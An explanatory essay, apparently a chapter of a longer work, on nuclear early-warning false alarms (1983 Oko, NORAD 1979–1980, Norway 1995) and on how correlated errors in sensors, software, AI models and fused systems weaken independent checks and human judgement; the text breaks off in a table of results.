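Forden and colleagues reconstructed the alarm from the positions of the satellite, the sun and the missile fields. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was just reaching the highest point of its orbit, and northern Europe was dark below it. The autumn equinox had passed three days earlier, and the line between day and night ran across the North Pole. They write that when the alarm sounded, a straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main US missile field, would have reached the sun.

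They suppose there were scattered clouds high above Malmstrom. Clouds normally spread sunlight in all directions, so only a little goes to any one place. In this alignment, the clouds could have acted as mirrors and sent a far brighter beam towards the satellite. They would also have been above much of the air that was supposed to absorb the light. In the example above, if the air over a high cloud let 90 per cent of the light pass straight up, more than half would get through along the slanted path. The satellite would receive about 30 times as much light as from a low cloud, even before any mirror effect.

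Oko satellites sent their images to computers on the ground, which first reported one launch, then others as different clouds caught the light. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) describes one missile followed by four more, and adds that Soviet ground radars detected nothing. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, judged the warning false, partly because there were so few missiles. On this reconstruction, that number depended on how many clouds were in the right place. In his account for PBS, Forden suggested that the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles if the sunlight had produced hundreds of reports.

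### How well the cloud explanation holds up

The cloud explanation comes from a reconstruction that Forden, Podvig and Postol published 17 years later, not from a published Soviet finding. They called the clouds a "guess" and their account "speculations based on our analysis". Later writers have been more definite. The National Security Archive quotes a Washington Post report that an investigation traced the alarm to sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds.

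Three months before the reconstruction appeared, The Washington Times (1999) quoted the analyst Zaloga, who blamed an early Oko false alarm on the heat of the sun itself appearing on the horizon. Podvig wrote in 2002 that the 1983 alarm was later attributed to software that could not handle reflections properly. This is compatible with the cloud explanation, because the software fault would explain why the computers accepted the light reflected from clouds.

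The stated alignment is hard to reconcile with the time of the alarm. Midnight in Moscow is early afternoon in Montana, when the late September sun is roughly 40 degrees above the horizon. A line from a satellite low in the northern sky through Malmstrom would run into the ground and point far from the sun. Level clouds would not have sent their brightest reflection to the satellite either, because a level mirror reflects light at the same angle at which it arrives. Tilted cloud surfaces might have, or ordinary scattered light from high clouds might have been enough. Sunlight remains the best explanation, but the mirror-like reflection is less certain than most retellings suggest.

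### The repairs

Forden and colleagues report that Oko's hardware and software were later changed to filter out these rare events. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on failures of automated systems, includes an article with a similar account, in which programmers rewrote the faulty program.

Neither account explains how the new filter worked. Forden and colleagues describe a simple method used by the American satellites, which scanned the Earth every ten seconds and recorded the light from squares about 1 km across. A real missile would usually move to another square by the next scan, while most natural sources of light would hardly move, so comparing successive scans removed many false signals. This might have rejected a sunlit cloud too, but there is no public record of whether Oko's software did this in 1983.

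The best-known fix was to add a second viewing angle. In May 1984, the satellite Cosmos 1546 reached geostationary orbit over the Atlantic, at 24 degrees west. It was the same model as the other Oko satellites and also viewed the missile fields at a grazing angle, but from a different direction. A mirror-like reflection travels in a narrow beam, so two satellites far apart are unlikely to receive it at once. Forden and colleagues concluded that at least one view would always be free of reflections. Podvig was more cautious and noted that sunlight and clouds could also blind the geostationary satellite.

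The Soviet Union may not have launched this satellite because of the alarm. According to Podvig, it had registered the position with the International Telecommunication Union in 1981 and had planned to start using it in 1982. The alarm may have sped up an existing plan. The satellite is therefore weak evidence for the cloud explanation, although Forden and colleagues cite it as consistent with their account. The second view was also unavailable from December 1986 to December 1987, when the position was empty.

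Oko's designers also helped later improvements by having the satellites send nearly all their data to the ground. The American satellites processed their data on board and sent down only about half of one per cent of it. Oko's data allowed engineers to build up a detailed record of clouds, sunlight and other natural backgrounds, which they could use to design better filters. The record could not include conditions that no satellite had yet encountered. Learned components have the same problem, known as distribution shift.

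### Was the system rushed into service?

Petrov believed that investigators tried to make him a scapegoat. According to Forden and colleagues, the investigators blamed human error because they did not want to admit that the Soviet Union had rushed flawed hardware into service. Petrov had an obvious interest in this version, but Podvig's history of the programme supports part of it.

Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground. These charges destroyed 11 of the first 31 satellites before engineers stopped fitting them in 1983. The Soviet military accepted the system for limited service in 1978, when it had at most two working satellites. Full combat duty began in 1982 with seven of the planned nine satellites, and Podvig writes that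 malfunctions and software problems continued after that.

It is fairer to conclude that the military put Oko into service with known defects than to call the system "rushed," which may suggest a short development. The first satellite flew in 1972, ten years before the system went on full duty. By 1982 Oko could watch the missile fields continuously, and for most of the day with more than one satellite.

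The defect behind the 1983 alarm may have been unknown beforehand, in which case the test programme matters more than the schedule. Until early 1981, the satellites flew in experimental positions from which they could not see the operational missile bases. Podvig thinks they were observing test launches from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, which gave them a similar view but with different ground and sky. Before autumn 1983, the satellites had spent only two autumn equinoxes in their operational positions, in 1981 and 1982. If the fault needed a particular alignment and high clouds in the right place, those two seasons could easily have passed without revealing it.

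### Other real signals

Other false warnings also began with something real. Some were misclassifications in the strict sense, in which the system mistook another object for a missile. In others, the system correctly detected a rocket but misjudged its path or purpose.

| Date | Sensor | What it detected | The error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | BMEWS radar at Thule, Greenland | The rising moon | Misidentified object |
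| 3 October 1979 | Mt. Hebo radar, Oregon | A rocket body about to fall from orbit | Misidentified object |
| 15 March 1980 | US warning sensors | A Soviet missile test | Misjudged path |
| 26 September 1983 | Cosmos 1382 satellite | Sunlight, probably off clouds | Misidentified signal |
| 25 January 1995 | Russian radars | A Norwegian research rocket | Misjudged type and purpose |

The public evidence on the 1960 case is thin. The article in the AI Incident Database mentions in a single sentence that a US warning radar mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile. The error is physically plausible. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from 3,000 miles away, the range of the BMEWS radars, returns in about 0.03 seconds, while one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent more pulses, and if it matches the echo to the latest one,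 the moon will seem much closer than it is.

The Mt. Hebo radar was used to detect submarine-launched missiles. In October 1979 it picked up a rocket body in a low, decaying orbit and, as Hart and Goldwater reported, produced a false report of a launch and an impact. An object falling out of orbit is fast, low and descending, much like an arriving warhead. This false alarm led to a threat assessment conference, probably the one that William Odom joined by telephone from the White House. The segment of the 427M that tracked objects in orbit also predicted when they would fall, according to GAO, so NORAD may already have had the information it needed to identify the object.

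In March 1980 Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during troop training. One of them seemed to be on a path that could reach the United States. Its threat fan, NORAD's term for the set of possible impact points, led to another threat assessment conference. These fans are always wide early in a flight. Over short distances, a missile's range grows with the square of its speed when the motor stops, so a 5 per cent error in the measured speed shifts the predicted impact point by about 10 per cent of the range. GAO attributed the March alert to the Mt. Hebo radar, but Hart and Goldwater mentioned that radar only for the October event. GAO may have confused the two events, or the radar may have been involved in both.

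Hart and Goldwater listed four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. Real objects prompted these two, and internal faults the other two.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, NASA and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Scientists had launched many rockets from there, but this one, a four-stage Black Brant XII, had an unusual configuration. Forden and colleagues compared its flight with that of a submarine-launched US Trident missile and found several coincidental similarities.

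The first two stages fell away too low for the Russian radars to detect. The third stage burned out below the radar horizon, but its momentum carried it into view behind the rest of the rocket, at about the distance and speed of a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage then climbed like a Trident in its second stage of powered flight. The rocket then shed its nosecone at about the same height and speed as a Trident would.

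The rocket was heading away from Russia, which should have been reassuring, but its path crossed the route that US land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A Trident missile on that path could have been meant to explode at high altitude and blind Russian radars before a larger attack. Russian satellites were watching the American missile fields at the time and, according to one analysis, would have shown that no such attack had begun. The Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, then ended the alert.

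Russia has never released official details, so the joint article infers what the radar computers did and concludes that the software would almost certainly raise an alarm at this pattern. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Forden's account for PBS goes further than the evidence when it describes Russia as briefly poised to launch a full-scale attack. The joint article acknowledges that nobody outside Russia knows what happened in most of the command structure, and that Russian experts took the outcome as proof that their system worked.

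The Norwegians had told the Russian government about the launch in advance, according to The Moscow Times' *False Report Of Missile Attack Sets Off Alarm*, but the notice did not prevent the alert. The news agency Interfax then reported that Russian forces had shot down a missile, and later withdrew the story.

### What the specifications left out

GAO considered the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable, but said false reports from radars could recur "because no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Such an exception is a real condition that the specification does not mention, so verification cannot find the problem, as with NORAD's filler messages. The sensor may measure the condition accurately and the computer may apply its rules correctly, but the system will still report an attack.

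Thule and Mt. Hebo seem to fit this description. Each radar received a real echo, but its rules did not adequately account for the source, which was the moon at Thule and a rocket body about to fall out of orbit at Mt. Hebo. NORAD as a whole knew well that objects fall out of orbit, but the Mt. Hebo radar's processing did not allow for this.

The Soviet alarm of 1983 probably fits too, although Oko's designers had considered sunlight on clouds. They relied on the grazing view and on overlapping satellites to deal with it, and apparently underestimated how bright a reflection could be under particular conditions. But Oko's specification is not public. If it required the software to reject such reflections, the programmers failed to meet it, and better verification could have caught the fault before the system went on duty.

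The 1995 alert was only partly a failure to anticipate an unusual signal. A rule that recognised Trident missiles by their stages and nosecone would have worked as intended, but its designers would not have allowed for a research rocket with the same profile. The Russian government had received notice of the launch beforehand, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. A more complete list of rocket types might have helped the radar software, as would a reliable way of passing on such notices.

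The Soviet test of March 1980 does not fit this pattern at all. The sensors had to detect missiles launched from submarines and estimate where they might land, and they did both. The United States was within the range of possible impact points, so the warning was a fair summary of the data available at that moment. A longer list of exceptions would not have helped. Only further tracking could have narrowed that range, and in a real attack it would have used up part of the few minutes available for a decision.

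## Independent confirmation and how it can be lost

Officers who cannot wait for more tracking can compare a warning with a second source. This helps only if the cause of an error in the first source does not also affect the second. Engineers call this property independence. A warning system can lose it even while gaining sensors, computers and software.

### Independence and redundancy

Two warning channels make independent errors when an error in one does not change the probability of an error in the other. Let A be the event that the first channel reports a missile when there is none, and B the same error in the second channel. Independence means that P(A given B) = P(A), so P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

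The definition applies to errors, not to reports in general. Two good sensors often agree because both report a missile when one is flying. To test whether false warnings are independent, engineers must therefore use only cases with no missile.

A redundant computer that runs the same program protects against a burnt-out part, but both computers will make the same mistake on an unusual input. Rechecking the same source has the same weakness, as the radar operators at Moorestown reportedly found in 1962.

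Suppose each of two channels errs once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, both err once in a million cases. Now suppose a tenth of each channel's errors come from a shared cause that always makes both err. That cause produces a joint error once in 10,000 cases. The remaining errors coincide less than once in a million cases. The channels therefore err together about once in 10,000 cases, or about 100 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

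When channels share a cause of error, improving each one separately does little to reduce the joint error rate. In this example, halving the unshared errors in both channels would reduce it by less than 1 per cent, while halving the shared errors would reduce it by almost half.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the channels have error rates *p* and *q*, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, then:

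P(both err) = *pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

The example above corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. Even a correlation of 0.001 would double the joint error rate, from one in a million to two in a million. Engineers would need many millions of test cases to tell those two rates apart.

### Independence in the historical incidents

According to Hart and Goldwater, officers in June 1980 had several reasons to reject the false data. The sensors' own displays showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts had different numbers.

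The sensor displays were an independent check on this fault because their data did not pass through NORAD's multiplexer. The command posts disagreed partly by luck, because the multiplexer's errors were random. If the multiplexer had put the same 200 missiles into every message, SAC, the Pentagon and the alternate centre in Maryland would all have displayed the same attack. Their agreement might have looked like confirmation, although all three depended on one device.

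The direct displays and NORAD's display could still share some faults, because both used data that the sensor's station had already processed. In March 1980 the computer at the new Pave Paws radar in California mistook a simulated target for a real one. Once that radar was in service and sending data to all four command posts, a similar error could have appeared on both kinds of display.

In 1983 Petrov had no satellite with a very different view of the American missile fields. Soviet radars relied on different physics, but they could detect warheads only once the warheads had risen above the horizon. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars gave Soviet leaders at most 15 minutes to decide, while the satellites gave them perhaps 30. Waiting for the radars would have used up about half the available time.

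The satellite the Soviet Union added over the Atlantic in 1984 could provide a quicker check against reflections. But it was the same model as the others, so a design fault could affect them all. A software fault could too, if the same software processed its images.

A second sensor that works on a different physical principle cannot correct a mistake about the purpose of a real rocket. In 1995, an infrared satellite with a view of the Norwegian launch would have confirmed what the Russian radars had detected. Useful independent evidence had to come from other sources, such as the absence of launches from American missile fields or the launch notice that never reached the radar crews.

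### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers once hoped to create independence by having several people write the same program separately. In this method, called N-version programming, all the versions receive the same input and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently.

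Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a small anti-missile program from the same specification. The program had to read up to 100 simulated radar echoes, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

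Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results for an input differed from the reference program's. The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs.

The programs' failures were far from independent. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

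About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, several students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment.

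Two programs can fail together because the same inputs are hard for both, even when no fault passes from one to the other. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on 9 per cent of those but on only one in 10,000 of the easy inputs. Each program then fails about once in 1,000 inputs overall. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail together about once in a million. Instead they do so about once in 12,000, even if chance alone decides which hard inputs each program gets wrong.

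### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that 200 acceptance tests were too few, that the program was too small to allow much diversity, and that a stricter method would have removed most of the faults. Avizienis called the work a "casual programming process".

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also pointed out that their critics had counted identical faults and had not tested for independence. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a low count of identical faults does not show that the programs fail independently.

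Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, but they could cite a later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, had taken part in that study. The objection about size is harder to dismiss, since all these experiments used students and small programs.

Voting still helps despite both results. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average failure rate was 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three with majority voting, about 18 times lower. Their published failure counts imply that the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.000001 if the programs had failed independently. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the voting system's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

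Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same task to AI coding agents, using 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contained them.

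Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, but much of this improvement did not depend on diversity. One very bad program accounted for more than half of the original average, and two better programs could usually outvote it. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. Of these, 10,296 contained at least two programs that never failed individually.

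Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a similar pattern across 12 models and 224 programming problems (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Voting among five programs achieved only 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have given, and less than 30 per cent when one model wrote all five. Failures coincided even more strongly on unusual inputs, such as those at the limits of the allowed range. Such inputs matter most in missile warning, where the system handles ordinary conditions every day.

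### Shared errors between learned models

The programs in these experiments follow written rules, even the programs that an AI agent wrote. Learned components could share errors for additional reasons, including similar training data. Most of the recent measurements concern language models, which answer questions and do not read sensors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Errors coincided more often between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. As models improve, a larger share of their errors may therefore coincide, even though they make fewer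 errors overall.

Other studies found strongly correlated errors in different tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1 per cent of the items.

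A standard formula converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent votes, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of models and *r* is their average correlation. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

The average correlation between pairs of models can make a large group look safer than it is. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3 per cent. With only 17 such problems, a few mistakes in the answer key would change the result noticeably.

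Buying models from different suppliers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models and measured how often both accepted the same false statement. When they used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity, pairs from different model families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. The joint error rate was only slightly lower for the mixed pairs, at 8.9 per cent compared with 9.8 per cent. With another type of classifier, the mixed pairs had a slightly higher joint error rate.

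These models made many errors, so about half of the joint errors would have occurred even without correlation. In a warning system with rare errors, correlation would matter much more. If two channels each err once in 1,000 cases, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint errors by more than a quarter, but the channels would still err together about 260 times as often as independent ones. Nobody has shown that the correlations between language models carry over to missile sensors, so this calculation is only an illustration.

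A study of aerial images is closer to the warning task. Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, trained ten very different types of model to identify land cover in a farming area from light at 204 wavelengths. The best and worst models differed widely in accuracy, but in one run all ten misclassified the same 1,779 of 39,191 test pixels. Across five runs with different random starting points, every model misclassified the same 1,156 pixels every time.

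In most of these errors, the models confused one type of land cover with another that had a similar spectrum. The researchers concluded that the sensor's data did not separate the two types clearly enough. All ten models were also trained on the same small part of one scene, which may have contributed. If the sensor data are the problem, a second model will not correct the error, but a sensor that measures something else might. The same reasoning led to dual phenomenology.

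### How fusion removes a check

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one assessment, and it can detect attacks better than separate sensors can. In the earlier invented example, harmless events scored 0 on average and missiles scored 4, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that there are now two such sensors with independent random errors:

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
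|---|---|---|
| One sensor scores at least 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Both sensors score at least 2 | 0.05% | 4.5% |
| Either sensor scores at least 2 | 4.5% | 0.05% |
| The two scores add up to at least 4 | 0.23% | 0.23% |

Requiring both sensors to agree almost eliminates false alarms but nearly doubles the number of missed missiles. Adding the two sensors' scores, a simple form of fusion, reduces both kinds of error tenfold. A faint infrared signal and a faint radar echo can together reveal a missile that neither sensor would report alone.

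Adding the scores also means that one sensor can no longer block an alarm. Suppose bright sunlight produces an infrared score of 5 while the radar detects nothing and scores 0. The total is 5, so the fused system reports a missile, whereas a rule requiring both sensors to agree would not. Fusion performs better under the random errors in the table but may perform worse when one sensor makes a large error, as probably happened in 1983.

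A learned fusion model can hide this problem, because training sets how much weight each sensor gets. If the infrared data were nearly always right in training, the model may give the radar little weight. It may also learn to treat a weak radar echo as a missile whenever the infrared signal is strong. An officer would then see apparent confirmation from two sensors, even though the infrared signal had influenced how the model interpreted the radar echo.

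The US military wants software of this general type. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for proposals by 24 September 2026. Its request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, calls for AI that combines radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified reports on space and missile threats. The software should display results within five seconds and send them directly to automated command systems. The request does not mention nuclear warning specifically.

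DIU wants each result to come with a confidence score and a record of the data behind it. An officer could learn from such a record that the software had used radar data, but not what a separate analysis of that data would have concluded.

Using one model for each sensor does not guarantee independence either. Nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack, so developers are likely to rely on simulations, and DIU favours bidders who can generate or use synthetic data. If an infrared model and a radar model are trained on the same simulator, both may miss what it leaves out. For example, if every large rocket near Norway in the simulator were a Trident, both models could learn to mistake a research rocket for one. A shared supplier could also introduce the same labelling mistake or software library into both.

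*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how a self-driving car's radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may both miss a stationary object. The two sensors use different physical signals, but the software for each can have trouble separating the object from its background. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that algorithms that combine sensor data are often designed on the assumption that faults are independent. A software delay or a calibration error can make this assumption false before the data are combined, even while every sensor appears to be working properly.

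### Keeping the channels separate

Engineers who favour fusion can reply that it does not have to replace the original channels. A system could use fusion to find faint signals early, but also process each sensor's data separately and compare the results. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses this method on road scenes, with one detector that reads only camera images and another that reads only lidar data. It then sorts each object by whether both detectors, one or neither found it.

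This answer is convincing for the fusion model itself. It would preserve the type of check that worked in June 1980. But the separate channels must also have different software, training data and simulators, or they may repeat the fused model's mistake. This would cost developers more than sharing them.

Comparing channels reveals an error only when they disagree. People had already labelled the road scenes, so the researchers could identify objects that both detectors had missed. A warning centre has no such labels during an alert, so it cannot distinguish two matching wrong reports from two correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial test that works without labels. They give two models a statement and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, the models must share an error. But the test cannot detect a shared error if both models accept only the false statement.

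The people who use the channels may also need separate duties. Hart and Goldwater recommended that the officers who decide whether an attack is under way should not also be responsible for responding to it. Sending a fused assessment straight to automated command systems would weaken that division, unless a person had to approve it first.

Separate channels will also disagree fairly often. In the table's example, the two sensors would disagree on about 4.5 per cent of harmless events. Some systems can respond safely to disagreement. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red whenever their results differed. Missile warning has no equivalent safe response, because dismissing the alarm could mean missing an attack and accepting it could lead to a mistaken launch. Somebody has to decide which channel to believe, usually within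 minutes.

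## Human judgement as a check

When two warning channels disagree, a person has to decide which to believe. In 1979, 1980 and 1983 the people on duty chose correctly, and officials have since treated human judgement as the safeguard that remains when machines fail. The record only partly supports that view. On 3 June 1980 officers knew within minutes that the warning was false, yet the alert went on for another half hour.

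### Why officers disbelieved the displays in June 1980

Hart and Goldwater concluded from interviews with Air Force staff that every command post had recognised the June data as false within minutes. Besides the lack of warnings from sensors and the disagreement between command posts, officers noticed that the displays did not follow the sequence of a real launch.

An officer could notice the odd sequence without knowing anything about the fault. For example, about 15 minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's display showed that 220 land-based missiles had already landed, but such missiles take twice that long to arrive.

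The most dependable of these clues was that the sensors had detected nothing, because the other two appeared only when errors were random. In November 1979 the false data came from a test scenario written to resemble an attack, so officers had to rely on the sensor data alone. Software that made plausible errors would also leave them without the other two clues.

### Petrov's decision in 1983

Petrov had weaker evidence against the warning, because the alarm came from one of the sensors. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) describes a siren, a wall panel that lit up with "LAUNCH", and a computer that rated the warning as highly reliable. As more reports came in, the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". Petrov had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and neither telescopes nor radars had confirmed the five reported by the satellite system.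 He also distrusted that system, which was new. He was not certain, but he telephoned his commanders and reported a false alarm.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes his reasoning explicit:

odds of an attack = [P(attack) × P(this warning, given an attack)] ÷ [P(false alarm) × P(this warning, given a false alarm)]

Suppose that the probability of an attack on any one night is one in a million, and that of a false alarm is one in 1,000. Suppose also that only one attack in 100 would appear as about five missiles, while half of all false alarms would. After a warning of about five missiles, the odds of an attack are then 1 to 50,000. If nearly every attack would appear as hundreds of missiles, but only one false alarm in 100 would, the odds after a warning of hundreds are about 1 to 10.

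Petrov's distrust of the system also affects this calculation. If he had thought false alarms were a hundred times rarer, the odds that a warning of five missiles was real would still have been only 1 to 500. But a warning of hundreds of missiles would have been about ten times as likely to be real as false. These numbers are invented, but they show why an officer who overestimates a machine's reliability may believe a false warning even after reasoning correctly.

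Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with five missiles was an assumption about American plans, and it could have been wrong. In 1995 a single rocket off Norway set off an alarm in the Russian warning system, possibly because one missile could have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack. An officer who applied Petrov's rule to a real missile of that kind would have missed the attack.

Petrov, whom many accounts call the man who saved the world, had no power to launch missiles or to stop others from launching them. Podvig told Korducki that Petrov worked several layers down the chain of command, in a post that monitored data, and that launch alerts moved up to higher command centres automatically. Soviet leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, which only enabled the system to transmit a launch order. By Podvig's account, they would have decided to fire only after direct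 evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

Podvig had been less definite about the same night in 2000, when he was one of Forden's co-authors. They wrote that Petrov's centre had to validate satellite warnings before they went to the main warning centre. They thought the General Staff might have received the reports automatically, because Petrov recalled its officers calling him for more information. They also described the arrangements for authorising a launch as unclear. Korducki's article cites no document for the more definite version.

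On either account, Petrov was the officer closest to the data, and he gave his superiors his assessment. If he had confirmed the warning, their decision would have been harder, but they would still have had to make it. Podvig credits him with "courage and guts" for contradicting a computer system that the Soviet military was proud of.

### The dispute over how well people performed

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly". The electronics had produced an error, and people had corrected it before anyone took an irrevocable step. They denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war. They expected more false alerts and wrote that the country would have to rely on the crews' collective judgement to recognise them.

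The senators were less comfortable with what happened after the officers had rejected the data, when there seemed to be "an air of confusion". They asked whether the same crews could have dealt with a real attack that began while they were still looking for the source of the false data. Officers under extreme pressure need procedures worked out in advance, but the senators doubted that any checklist could cover every scenario.

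Podvig reads the same records less favourably. He argues that officers gave great weight to a display of random numbers even though they could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. He finds no good explanation for the threat assessment conference of 3 June, and thinks the senators were too generous in saying that the duty officer called it to close the incident. He also criticises SAC for sounding its alarm again on 6 June, when everyone knew that the system was producing errors, and for then keeping its crews on alert for 13 minutes after the display conference had ended. In his view, officers followed checklists over their own judgement, and the checklists were based on the assumption that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute. None of the checklists gave an officer the option of reporting that the machine was behaving inexplicably and should not be trusted.

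Hart and Goldwater asked whether people had prevented a disaster, while Podvig asked how quickly they had acted on what they knew. The NORAD staff paper's times for 3 June support both readings. At 2:28, three minutes after SAC's first false display, NORAD reported that all was clear, but SAC did not end its alert until 2:58. A submarine-launched missile would have landed in half that time. Some of the delay was reasonable because false numbers kept appearing until 2:43, but that does not explain why the Pentagon called a higher-level conference six minutes later.

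The bomber alerts are better evidence of the officers' instructions than of their judgement. SAC had told its duty officer to alert the crews on any indication of attack. If that instruction was still in force on 6 June, the officer had to sound the alarm whether or not the numbers were believable. Hart and Goldwater defended the early alert as prudent and reversible, which is a convincing defence of a single alarm but a weaker defence of a rule that left the officer no choice when a known fault returned.

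In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan compared two theories of accidents with the history of American nuclear weapons, including incidents like these. One holds that an organisation can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if its leaders put safety first and provide backups, training and ways to learn from mistakes. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little slack. Sagan found more support for Perrow's theory. He thought that organisations learn too little from near misses, partly because leaders want their organisations to appear safe.

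Sagan considers it a mistake to treat a successful rescue as evidence that the system is sound. The months before June 1980 fit his account well. NORAD promised safeguards after November 1979 but had two more leaks of test data in March. The officers who saw the false numbers on 28 May rightly disregarded them, but the fault remained and produced false numbers again six days later. The repairs made later in 1980 are evidence against his account, since NORAD did learn from the June alarms once they had become a public embarrassment.

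### Experiments on automation bias

Nobody measured how much the officers of 1980 trusted their displays, but psychologists have studied similar situations. They use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output over other available evidence. This bias can lead a person to act on a wrong alert, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it.

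Over-reliance on automation and aversion to it have both contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system killed three people. The system made tracking and identification errors, and its crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, give the USS Vincennes as an example of aversion. They write that in 1988 the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress and shot the aircraft down.

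Horowitz and Kahn ran their experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

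People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for those with a little more background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But this measure includes changes prompted by correct advice, so it shows reliance, not necessarily bias. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so they may have been wise to take advice.

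In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. Their main comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| Result | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
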